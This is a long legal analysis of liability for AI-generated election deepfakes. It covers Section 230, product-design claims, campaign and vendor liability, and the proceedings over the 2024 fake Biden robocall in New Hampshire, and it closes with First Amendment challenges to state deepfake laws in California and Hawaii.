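Section 230, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a campaign uploads a fake to a platform, a candidate can sue the campaign but usually not the platform. The law overrides inconsistent state law, including state criminal law, but does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether "intellectual property" includes state rights over a person's likeness. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Montana, has said it does not, so a candidate who sues a platform under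 Montana's trademark-like right probably cannot rely on the intellectual property exception.

AB 2655, a California law passed in 2024, tried to give platforms a duty of their own. According to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), platforms with at least a million users in California had to let people report election deepfakes, respond to each report within 36 hours, and remove or label deepfakes that met the legal definition. They also had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find copies of fakes they already knew about. If a platform did not comply, candidates and officials could ask a court to order removal or labelling. The test for a fake was whether it would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person, so the platform's intentions did not matter.

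In 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230, a federal statute, pre-empts (overrides) California's AB 2655. California appealed, arguing that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial discretion, that it does not require them to monitor posts actively, and that it only imposes a duty to follow the law. X replied that choosing whether to keep, label or remove a user's post is what publishers do. It added that if a duty "to follow the law" were enough, any state could escape Section 230 by writing its demands into a statute.

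X's argument is stronger under the Ninth Circuit's existing decisions. A platform would also have to exercise judgement under AB 2655 to decide whether each reported video meets the definition. This would be a large task, because the judge found that at least 866 people counted as candidates in the 2026 elections. He also ruled that AB 2655 violated Section 230's protection for services that give users technical means to restrict objectionable material. That holding looks less secure, because AB 2655 penalised companies for failing to offer adequate tools, and the provision protects companies that do offer them.

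Even a platform with a good Section 230 defence may have to go through a trial before an appeals court considers it. In *CA v. Meta* (2026), a lower court had refused to dismiss some claims against Meta on Section 230 grounds, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal because it came too early. EPIC, a privacy research group, explains that American courts strongly prefer a single appeal at the end of a case, and few rulings qualify for an earlier one. Such a platform may therefore settle to avoid the expense of a trial.

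### Does Section 230 cover what a model generates?

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects AI companies from liability for what their models generate. It applies only to information from "another information content provider", a term that covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A company whose model writes a false confession seems at least partly responsible for creating it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have said that it was not meant to protect generative AI.

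The strongest argument for protection is that the user supplies the idea and the software only carries it out, as a word processor does. This argument is plausible when a customer types the exact words and a cloning service reads them aloud, but much weaker when the customer asks for "the harshest ad you can" and the model adds a false claim of bribery. The Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that a website loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. By that test, a court should ask who supplied the falsehood. The worker who typed "Show her admitting to a bribe" supplied it himself, so the company would have a reasonable claim to protection.

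The Munich ruling against Google similarly depended on who supplied the content. According to Techdirt, the judges contrasted the AI summary with an ordinary list of search results.

If Section 230 does not cover generated output, a state could impose duties on tool providers that it cannot impose on platforms. Requiring a social network to label a video conflicts with Section 230, but requiring the company that generated the video to embed the same label might not. The tool provider would then be a better legal target than the platform, though only the platform can act after the video appears.

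### Negligent and defective design

A plaintiff who sues for negligence or a defective product does not have to show that the supplier wanted anyone to make a fake. In a defective-design case, she usually identifies a safer design the company could have adopted at reasonable cost. A voice-cloning service could refuse to copy a voice until the speaker reads a consent statement aloud, and an attack-ad tool could require a recording or document for every quotation. A safer design is harder to identify for a general-purpose model. The developer can train it to refuse requests to fake a named candidate, but a request for a script about fire stations looks harmless even if the script will be used in a fake.

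In the gun case, Mexico had to argue that Smith & Wesson aided and abetted crimes because a federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, including negligence suits, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes. That statute covers only the gun industry, so a candidate could at least bring a negligence claim against a toolmaker.

Design claims also fit the cases that intent-based rules handle worst, in which no one meant to deceive. If a worker asks for an honest summary and the tool invents a confession, the tool's design is the obvious explanation. The toolmaker has a stronger defense if a consultant orders a fake confession, because it can argue that the consultant's deliberate act caused the harm.

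Plaintiffs have begun to win on claims about product design, though not in cases about elections. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In Los Angeles, a young woman won a verdict against Meta and Google for harming her mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's reply that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. A platform that recommended a deepfake would probably make the same argument and would have a stronger case, because the harm from a deepfake such as a fake confession comes almost entirely from its content.

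A candidate would also face obstacles that these plaintiffs did not. Product-liability law mainly compensates physical injury and property damage, while she has lost reputation and perhaps votes. Courts may hesitate to impose a general duty to protect strangers from that kind of loss. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1988, when the preacher Jerry Falwell sued *Hustler* over a parody, that public figures cannot avoid the actual malice requirement by relabelling a defamation claim. A toolmaker would ask for the same protection. She could answer that she is challenging a missing safeguard rather than a statement, but that argument is untested for political ads. Ayres and Balkin's comparison between a language model and a defective product is therefore more useful to a legislature writing a new duty than to a candidate suing under existing law.

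### Employers, contractors and candidates

A campaign, like any employer, is liable in civil law for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did not know about them and had forbidden them. If its digital director posts a video that she knows is fake, the campaign is normally liable. It might not be if she posted the video from her own account while on holiday.

This rule applies even where the law requires actual malice. In Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing (1974), a reporter wrote a newspaper feature about a widow and implied that he had spoken to her, when she had not been at home. The Supreme Court held the publisher liable for his deliberate falsehoods although there was no evidence that it knew about them. But the rule only transfers an employee's fault to the employer, so it does not help a candidate if the AI agent invented the confession and no employee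 suspected it.

Most campaign vendors are independent contractors, and a client is usually not liable for a contractor's wrongful acts unless it ordered them, chose the contractor carelessly, or authorised the contractor to speak on its behalf. A vendor that posts an ad ending with the campaign's name is arguably speaking for the campaign, so a court could well hold the campaign liable if the vendor's staff knew the ad was false. The contract may require the vendor to repay the campaign, but that does not affect the targeted candidate's right to sue.

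American agency law treats an AI agent, like other computer programs, as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. The ads it posts are the user's acts, so a campaign cannot escape an effect-based rule by blaming the software. But a tool has no knowledge that can be attributed to its user, so the software cannot supply the knowledge that an intent-based rule requires.

A company can be criminally liable for what its employees do, but a candidate or manager is normally guilty only if they took part in the offence, encouraged it or helped commit it. The Minnesota rule that makes a convicted candidate forfeit the nomination therefore does not apply just because a staff member broke the law.

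### Adding together what employees know

Some courts have gone further and combined the knowledge of several employees. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank did not file the reports that federal law required for these withdrawals. The judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the remaining parts, the bank knew them all. An appeals court upheld the bank's conviction, reasoning that companies divide up information and should not benefit from doing so.

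Other judges object that this method can attribute a guilty mind to an organisation when none of its employees had one. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected it in a fraud case against Science Applications International, a government contractor, because the company could have been liable even if no employee knew that a claim was false. The objection is strong where a law punishes deliberate lying, since a lie requires someone to understand that the statement is untrue. It is weaker where the law requires only that an organisation use information it already had, as with the bank's reports. The appeals court in the bank case also relied on evidence of the bank's flagrant indifference to its obligations, not only on its employees' combined knowledge.

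If a court combined what the vendor's employees knew about invented quotations and unreviewed ads, that knowledge could amount to recklessness about the whole batch. It still would not include the fact that the opponent never made this speech, because only the campaign's staff know that and the doctrine combines knowledge only within one organisation. A campaign that hires outside firms therefore has a protection it would lose if it employed the same people directly.

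Legislators could reduce this advantage by requiring the parties to pass information along the chain. For instance, a vendor might have to tell its client in writing which ads no person had reviewed. A campaign that ran those ads anyway would find it much harder to claim that it had not considered the risk.

### The British rule on a candidate's agents

British election law separates the candidate's guilt from the validity of the election. Under the Representation of the People Act 1983, an election is void if a special election court finds the winner guilty of a corrupt or illegal practice, either personally or through agents. Corrupt practices include bribery and impersonating voters. "Agent" has a wide meaning and can include volunteers whose help the candidate has accepted. The candidate may therefore lose the seat without having known about the offence.

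In 2015 an election court removed Lutfur Rahman, the mayor of Tower Hamlets in east London, after finding him guilty of some corrupt or illegal practices personally and of others through his agents. The case illustrates how candidates can be liable for their agents' conduct. But Rahman's own conduct was enough to remove him, so the case did not test the harshest use of that rule, which is to remove a candidate solely for what agents did.

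The rule gives candidates a strong reason to supervise everyone who works for them, and it does not send an innocent person to prison. But it can overturn the choice of thousands of voters because of one reckless supporter. To limit this, the court may spare a candidate if the offences were trivial, he took reasonable steps to prevent them, neither he nor his election agent (the person officially responsible for his campaign) approved of them, and the campaign was otherwise clean.

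The Act's rule on false statements is more lenient. It is an illegal practice to publish a false statement about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the result, unless the publisher had reasonable grounds to believe it. If an ordinary agent does this, the winner loses the seat only if he or his election agent authorised or paid for the statement, or if the court finds that it materially helped him win. A fake confession to bribery would fall within this rule, and a winner whose campaign paid to circulate it could lose the seat even if nobody on the campaign had watched it. The fire station ad probably would not, because it concerns the opponent's policy and not her character. If the campaign had neither paid for nor approved the statement, the court would have to decide whether it materially helped the candidate win, which is very hard to prove.

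### What exemptions for suppliers leave uncovered

American legislatures often exempt suppliers from liability. Hawaii's Act 191 did so before the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck it down in a ruling that quotes the exemptions in full. Broadcasters, cable operators and satellite services were exempt unless they had been involved in creating the fake. Online, cloud and streaming services were exempt for other people's content unless they knew that it was deceptive and intended to deceive someone living in the state.

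The same clause exempted the "developer or provider of any technology used in the creation" of the fake, but the exception for knowledge and intent named only the online, cloud and streaming services. Read literally, a company that made only software for faking candidates would have kept its exemption even if it knew what a customer was doing. A voice-cloning website might also count as an online service, and so could lose the exemption. The drafters may have meant the exception to cover everyone, but a court would be reluctant to extend a criminal law beyond its words.

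Even under the generous reading, suppliers faced a much easier standard than campaigns. A campaign broke the law by acting recklessly, but an online service lost its exemption only if it knew about the deception and intended to deceive, which few companies do. A platform could have received the candidate's letter, confirmed that the video was fake and left it up for the advertising money without losing its exemption.

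There are good reasons to protect suppliers from liability. A tool provider does not know whether a quotation is real, and one that fears liability may block satire or any mention of a candidate. Broadcasters cannot legally censor candidates' ads, so it would be unfair to punish them for what the ads contain. A campaign can also usually prevent the harm more easily than a supplier can.

But a law that relies on the campaign to catch fabricated claims has to give it a reason to check. Under Hawaii's recklessness standard, a manager who never considered whether the ads contained fabrications would probably have escaped liability, and so would the companies whose software generated them. The vendor would have been liable only if its staff had noticed the risk. Exempting suppliers is reasonable if the campaign and vendor must take care, and an intent-based rule for campaigns is easier to defend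 if suppliers have duties of their own. Together, the exemption and the recklessness standard could have meant that no company had to try to prevent the fire station ad, although several were able to.

Legislators could instead make the exemption depend on precautions. One model is the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. An equivalent rule for cloning services might protect those that verify consent, keep records linking each output to an account, and act on complaints from candidates. The European Union requires providers to take one such precaution, marking AI-generated output. In the United States, other regulators sometimes fill part of the gap, as when a telephone carrier paid to settle federal claims over a fake Biden call.

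An exemption of this kind works only if the company would otherwise be at risk of liability. In the Cox case, Sotomayor warned that the copyright exemption had become useless because providers no longer faced any realistic liability. Cox's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the exemption would do nothing in future. A state that wants a cloning service to verify consent would therefore have to make it liable for carelessness before offering it an exemption for taking care.

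## One fake Biden call under several liability rules

The best-known election deepfake in the United States is a telephone call that thousands of New Hampshire voters received on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. In it, a cloned voice of President Joe Biden advised them not to vote in the primary. State prosecutors, a federal regulator and a voters' organisation all brought proceedings over the call, under laws that require very different states of mind. Because the facts are the same in each proceeding, the case comes close to a test in which only the liability rule changes.

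### Who did what

The fullest account is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a penalty decision by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks. FCC staff had emails, texts and a recorded interview with Steven Kramer, the political consultant who planned the call. Kramer said he wrote the script himself. He included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, and told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that people who voted in the primary couldn't vote in November.

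On the Saturday morning, Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew AI tools. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024) identifies him as Paul Carpenter. Carpenter made two recordings on the website of Eleven Labs, a voice-cloning company, and sent them back a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

Kramer also chose the number that would appear on voters' phones. Biden's name was not on the ballot, and a committee was urging Democrats to write it in. Kramer looked up the committee's filings and picked the number of its treasurer, Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

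He hired a calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, and sent it the recording, Sullivan's number and a list of likely Democratic voters. With his permission, the firm added a closing sentence telling listeners to ring Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. It placed 9,581 calls that Sunday evening on the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. A carrier, Lingo Telecom, put some of them on the telephone network (3,978, by the plaintiffs' count in the later civil suit) and vouched for Life's right to use Sullivan's number.

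Kramer had also worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden for the Democratic nomination. He said he was hired to get Phillips onto the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, and that the campaign knew nothing about the call. The campaign also denied any involvement, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer said Carpenter and the calling firm were unaware of his plan too. His claim about the firm is hard to accept in full, because the firm had the recording and supplied its last sentence.

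None of the proceedings named Carpenter, Eleven Labs or the Phillips campaign as a defendant.

### The criminal trial

The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, based on 13 residents who had received the call. By the trial, 11 of each remained. The state's voter suppression law punishes anyone who knowingly tries to use deceptive or misleading information to deter a person from voting, so prosecutors did not have to find a voter who had stayed at home.

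Kramer admitted arranging the call and testified that he meant it as a warning about the dangers of AI. His lawyers also made two arguments that did not depend on his motive, as Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges* (2025). They said the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll that the national party had not approved. They also said he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in New Hampshire. The jury acquitted Kramer on every count on 13 June 2025.

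Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say whether the jurors believed his account of his motive, accepted one of the technical arguments or had a doubt. The technical arguments could have cleared him without any finding about his state of mind, so the verdict is poor evidence that intent is too hard to prove.

Kramer can use his explanation that he meant the call as a warning to rebut only the claim that he was trying to keep people from voting. It doesn't help him against a claim that he intended to deceive listeners, because he knew the voice was fake and his demonstration could work only if they took it for Biden's.

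The evidence on Kramer's motive is mixed. He told investigators that he chose Sullivan partly for her media contacts and because he knew she would "blow it up", which is consistent with wanting publicity. But he first asked the calling firm for about 25,000 calls, when a few hundred would have made the news, and he targeted likely voters. He also kept quiet for a month. The morning after the calls, he sent Carpenter a link to the news coverage with the word "shhhhhhh" and told him that nobody could trace a spoofed call (one that shows a false number). He took responsibility three days after Carpenter named him on NBC News. The secrecy is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone staging an anonymous warning would not want to be caught either.

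### The caller-ID penalty

The federal Truth in Caller ID Act forbids causing a caller-ID service to knowingly transmit misleading information "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". It does not regulate what the caller says, so Kramer would not have broken this law if he had played the same fake Biden message but shown his own number. The FCC did, however, treat the cloned voice as evidence of his intent.

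In September 2024 the commissioners found both an intent to defraud and an intent to harm. For fraud they used the traditional elements except the victim's reliance on the lie, so they had to find a false statement about something important, knowledge that it was false, and an intent to deceive. They did not have to find that anyone believed the message or missed the vote.

The commissioners' case on deception is strong because Kramer planned the script, voice and number to reinforce one another. He told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a call from within the state. Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. The commissioners treated his remark about people "who thought they were duped" as an admission, but he made it while arguing for regulation to protect those people.

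The finding about Sullivan does not depend on any theory about the election. By about eight o'clock that evening she had received eleven calls from strangers, and she spent the next day correcting the false message. Kramer knew from experience that people ring back to complain about automated calls. Even if he wanted only publicity, he was practically certain to cause her this trouble, and tort law would treat that practical certainty as intent.

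The FCC's staff checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls. The commissioners charged their usual $1,000 for each call checked, then doubled the total to $6 million because the violations were intentional, egregious and substantially harmful.

Kramer acknowledged receiving the proposed penalty but never answered it, so no one challenged the evidence before the commissioners adopted the penalty. Nathan Simington, one of the five commissioners, dissented.

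### Lingo and the duty to check

The FCC's case against Lingo did not depend on anyone's intent to deceive. American carriers use STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the carrier that first handles a call attaches a digital signature showing how far it can vouch for the caller's number. In its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), the FCC proposed a $2 million penalty because Lingo had wrongly vouched for the fake Biden calls without making reasonable checks on its customer.

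Lingo answered that it had relied on Life's contractual statements, which the FCC's staff described as a one-page form backed by no checks. In a statement attached to the FCC notice, one commissioner wrote that this was not an unreasonable defence, because the agency had never required a higher standard. That criticism of the agency is fair, because a carrier that reads "reasonable" in a rulebook cannot tell how many documents to ask for, just as a campaign lawyer in Minnesota cannot tell how many checks on a clip are enough.

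In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million. It also agreed to do more thorough checks on its customers and the companies that pass calls to it, and to follow strict caller ID authentication rules. The law firm Perkins Coie observed that nothing in the settlement indicated that Lingo knew what the calls were. A rule requiring knowledge of the deception would probably not have made Lingo liable.

### The ruling on AI voices

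On 8 February 2024, while Kramer was still silent, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). The TCPA generally forbids calling homes with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has agreed in advance. The ban applies regardless of the caller's intent or whether the message is true, so a candidate who clones her own voice to read out her real platform can break it.

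The ruling made little difference to the Biden call, which was already covered because it was a recording. It matters more for an AI voice that holds a live conversation, because nobody has recorded the words beforehand.

The consent rule also exempts some political calls. TCPAWorld's *New Hampshire Deepfake Scandal TCPA Lawsuit* (2025), a law blog's account of the civil suit, explains that campaigns may send recorded calls to landlines without consent if they meet certain conditions, including a working way to opt out. The FCC's rules also require such messages to identify the caller. Voice Broadcasting and Life relied on the political exemption in that suit. The judge rejected their argument because the only opt-out they pointed to was Sullivan's personal phone number, not because the calls imitated Biden.

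### The League's civil suit

In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued Kramer, Life and Lingo, and later added Voice Broadcasting as a defendant. They brought claims under the TCPA, two state laws on political calls, and section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, or attempting to do so.

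Lingo argued that a merely deceptive call intimidates nobody. In its Statement of Interest, the U.S. Department of Justice replied that a deceptive message can also intimidate, and that courts should ask how a reasonable recipient who knew the context would react. Under the Department's reading, a plaintiff need not prove what the defendant intended, or that the call caused a voter to stay home. Section 11(b) would then work much like the reasonable-viewer test in deepfake statutes, except that courts would consider whether a reasonable person would be intimidated by the message instead of whether they would believe it.

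In March 2025 District Judge Steven McAuliffe refused to dismiss the claims against the two calling firms. He wrote that the message "was designed to make voters fearful of voting in the primary", according to Free Speech For People (2025), a legal advocacy group that represented the plaintiffs. "Intimidation" seems too strong a word for a friendly voice using a folksy catchphrase. The judge was deciding only whether the claim could go forward, and the companies settled before trial.

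The League had also asked for a preliminary injunction against similar calls. A magistrate judge recommended refusing it in September 2024, and McAuliffe refused it in March 2025, after the November 2024 election.

The League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal With Prejudice* (2025) permanently ended the claims against Lingo, on settlement terms that the parties kept confidential. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), Voice Broadcasting and Life acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". They paid no damages but agreed to collect a signed statement for every caller ID, have a staff member listen to each recording before calling begins, and drop and report any client who sends spoofed or intimidating calls. A similar review duty would have required a person to check the fire station ad.

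Kramer never responded to the suit, and the court entered a default against him in August 2024. A party in default concedes the facts in the complaint, though a judge still checks that they amount to a legal wrong. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc recommended judgment against him on all four claims. She assumed without deciding that private plaintiffs can sue under section 11(b), a question on which courts disagree. She also held him liable under the TCPA for what the calling firms did, although he did not place the calls himself.

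All three voters had realised that the caller was not Biden, and all three had voted. Under a rule that required actual deception or a lost vote, they would have won nothing. Each received $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. Most of Kramer's liability did not depend on intent, but Saint-Marc tripled each voter's total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly and wilfully.

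She relied heavily on the FCC's conclusions for that finding and called them persuasive. Kramer had not contested those conclusions either, so the evidence of intent in this case came from another case he had not defended.

She also wrote a nationwide injunction. One clause bars Kramer from using automated election calls that contain a recording "convincingly altered" to make someone appear to say something they did not, unless that person agrees. The clause does not require that he intend to deceive. McAuliffe's *Order* (2025) approved her recommendations on 20 November, after nobody objected.

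### Whether anyone paid

Kramer told the Associated Press on the day of his acquittal that he would not pay the FCC's $6 million fine. The order gave him thirty days to pay, after which the agency could refer the matter to the Justice Department for collection. In a collection suit, the government would have to prove the violation from scratch, and Kramer could contest the evidence.

He said much the same about the $22,500 he owes the three voters. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls that mimicked Biden*. But the court had entered the default almost ten months before the acquittal. Saint-Marc also noted that the verdict did not block civil claims under other statutes with a lower burden of proof.

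Lingo does seem to have paid. In September 2024 the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, wrote of the carrier "ultimately paying $1,000,000".

### What the comparison can show about intent

| Proceeding | State of mind required | How it ended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State prosecution of Kramer | Knowingly trying to deter voters by deception, for the felony counts | Jury trial | Acquitted on all 22 counts |
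| FCC caller-ID case against Kramer | Knowledge, plus intent to defraud or cause harm | Penalty order; he did not respond | $6 million |
| FCC case against Lingo | None; a lack of reasonable checks was enough | Settlement | $1 million and stricter checks |
| League's suit against Kramer | Mostly none; knowledge for part of the state claims and for triple damages | Default judgment | $22,500 and an injunction |
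| League's suit against the companies | Mostly none | Settlements | New checks at the calling firms; Lingo's terms confidential |

Kramer's cases give only limited support to effect-based rules. In the first and fourth rows, he was acquitted of the charges that depended on intent and lost under rules that mostly did not. But he also lost before the FCC under the caller-ID law, which requires a fairly demanding kind of intent.

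In every row, the outcome matches whether Kramer fought the case, and he won the only one he fought. The jurors also had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, while the FCC and the civil court needed only a preponderance of the evidence. The prosecution faced arguments over whether the primary counted and whether Biden was a candidate, which did not arise under the caller-ID law. With so many differences, nobody can say how much the mental element affected the outcomes.

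The comparison is more useful for deciding what a defendant must have intended or known. Kramer's claim that he meant the call as a public-spirited warning could answer the charge that he wanted to stop people voting. It is a poor answer to the charge that he wanted them to believe a false number, and no answer to the claim that he knew strangers would pester Sullivan. A legislature writing an intent-based rule may gain more by basing liability on a narrow fact that the defendant plainly knew than by lowering the standard from purpose to recklessness.

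The companies are a better test of rules that don't require intent, because nobody had shown that Lingo meant to deceive. Lingo apparently paid a penalty for failing in its duty to check, and the civil suit changed how the calling firms handle messages. Kramer, whose intent was the best documented, has refused to pay anything.

Kramer chose every word the cloned voice spoke, including "malarkey", and explained why in emails and interviews, so the case does not test liability for a message that no person wrote. If he had told an AI agent to lower turnout and let it choose the words and the phone number, most of that evidence would not exist. But Lingo would still have vouched for a number its customer had no right to use, and the three voters would still have received a recorded call they had never agreed to.

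## What American free speech law allows

None of the penalties over the Biden call came from a law about deepfakes. Laws written specifically for election deepfakes have done worse in court because the First Amendment bars the government from restricting free speech. Judges have used it against both intent-based and effect-based rules, for different reasons. Liability that doesn't depend on what the speaker knew makes honest people afraid to speak, while liability based only on the speaker's dishonesty lets officials punish lies that hurt nobody.

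### Why the state must usually prove fault

Eleazar Smith owned a bookshop in Los Angeles, where a city ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, even if the bookseller did not know what was in it. In Smith v. California (1959), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. The justices reasoned that a bookseller who could go to jail for a book he had not read would stock only the few he had inspected, so customers would lose access to lawful books along with obscene ones. They chose not to decide what mental state a law would have to require.

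The volunteer who shares thirty clips a day is in much the same position as Smith, and so is a platform. The reasoning fits a campaign less well, because a campaign can watch its own ads before they run.

Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974) extended the idea to civil suits. Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a young man whom a policeman had killed. A magazine published by the John Birch Society, a far-right group, falsely called Gertz a communist and said he had helped to frame the officer. The Supreme Court held that states could let private citizens like Gertz sue for defamation more easily than politicians, but could not "impose liability without fault". In practice, private citizens must prove at least negligence. Those who prove only negligence can recover only for actual injury, while those who prove actual malice can also receive damages without proving injury.

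In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making threats, prosecutors must show that he at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and some of them frightened her badly. Colorado's courts asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough for a conviction.

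By analogy with Counterman, a deepfake prosecution might need more than proof that a reasonable viewer would believe the video. Minnesota's law does not require an intent to deceive, but a comedian would have a good argument against a conviction under Counterman if half her audience took her deepfake seriously.

These cases concern laws that punish speech for its content. States and Congress have more freedom when a law applies regardless of content, which is why the federal ban on recorded calls without consent requires no proof of intent. In 2020 political consultants asked the Supreme Court to strike down that ban. The justices removed an exception for calls about government debts, because it favoured one subject over others, and left the ban in force.

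### Why a lie is not enough

In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the Stolen Valor Act, a federal law against lying about military medals. Prosecutors had charged Xavier Alvarez under the act for falsely saying at a 2007 meeting of a California water board that he had won the Medal of Honor.

The six justices who struck down the law did not agree on a test. Justice Kennedy, writing for four of them, rejected the idea that the First Amendment does not protect false statements as a category. He accepted that governments can punish some lies, such as fraud, perjury and impersonating an official, because each causes a specific harm. Alvarez's lie had gained him nothing, and anyone could have exposed it by checking a list of recipients. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, preferred a less strict test but still rejected the law because he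 thought Congress could have written a narrower one. Congress did so the next year, limiting the offence to people who lie about medals to obtain money or some other tangible benefit.

Breyer also thought a political lie was more likely than most lies to change what people do, but that prosecuting one was especially dangerous because the prosecution could itself change the election result. Courts have mostly shared his concern about prosecution. Between 2014 and 2016 they struck down laws against false campaign statements in Minnesota, Massachusetts and Ohio, even though the Minnesota and Ohio laws covered only people who knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Massachusetts had argued that elections give a state more power to restrict speech, a claim its highest court called "remarkable", according to *Answering Brief of Appellees* (Bursch, Scruggs and colleagues,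 2026), written for the video platform Rumble and several satirists.

Courts usually test such laws by strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard in American constitutional law. It applies when a law singles out speech by its subject or message. The state must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive method would work. Bursch and colleagues point out that, by the Supreme Court's count, only one law restricting speech has passed, in a national security case. That count leaves out Burson v. Freeman (1992), in which four justices found that Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place met the standard, largely because the ban was so limited.

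### Kohls v. Bonta

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a video in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and in September signed two bills on election deepfakes. AB 2655, which a court later struck down under Section 230, applied to platforms, and AB 2839 applied to people who distribute the fakes. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say in *Kohls v. Bonta*, their account of the case, that they sued within minutes of the signing.

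California's AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive media of a candidate that was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It required malice, defined as knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. It also covered fakes of election officials and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. So the law combined the mental state from defamation law with a test of likely effect, which looks like a sensible compromise.

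Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and the free speech clause of the state constitution. He rejected California's comparison of the law to defamation and fraud laws on three points.

California argued that lies "meant to deceive viewers and manipulate voters" do real harm. Mendez answered that, under Alvarez, intent to deceive is not enough, because the Constitution protects even a knowing falsehood unless it causes a harm the law recognises. He noted that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie or been injured. He also found "reasonably likely" harm speculative, and harm to "electoral prospects" too vague for defamation law to recognise. He objected most to the range of people who could sue. Defamation law gives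 a claim to the person defamed, but AB 2839 let any recipient of the content sue for damages, even against someone who had only reposted it. A partisan could therefore sue his candidate's critics without having been harmed himself.

I find the last point the most convincing. The first two are weaker than they look because the older laws do not always require proof of harm. Gertz allows presumed damages, perjury does not require a deceived jury, and a federal mail fraud conviction does not require that anyone fell for the scheme. But each of those laws protects something definite, such as a reputation, money or the honesty of a trial. A candidate's chances of winning are much harder to define, and every legitimate attack ad is meant to reduce them.

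Mendez also found that AB 2839 favoured one side of an argument, because it banned fakes that made a candidate look bad but not fakes that made her look heroic. Courts treat this as viewpoint discrimination, which is harder to defend than a restriction on a whole subject.

Mendez did accept that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, partly because of the Biden call. But the law failed because the state had not shown that milder methods, such as fact-checking, public education and ordinary defamation suits, would not work. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users attach corrections to posts.

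AB 2839 also violated the due process clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires laws to be clear enough to follow. Mendez gave the example of a fake in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might help or harm her depending on who saw it. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris video, which had started the dispute, was illegal, the lawyer took no position. A satirist is unlikely to be able to classify such a video if the state cannot.

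A satirist could comply with the law by adding a disclaimer, but Mendez wrote that a compulsory label on parody "would kill the joke". The disclaimer also had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen.

The injunction against AB 2839 stops state officials from enforcing the law against Kohls and his two fellow plaintiffs, the Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert. It does not expressly protect anyone else or bind private recipients who want to sue. A defendant in a private suit would have to persuade a state judge to follow Mendez's reasoning, though that would probably not be difficult. News reports and trackers often describe the law as blocked, which slightly overstates the result.

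### Babylon Bee v. Lopez

Hawaii's lawyers defended Act 191 by pointing to its mental element, which required that a person distribute a fake recklessly and "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park of the federal district court in Hawaii held that this requirement did not narrow the law at all and made it harder to understand.

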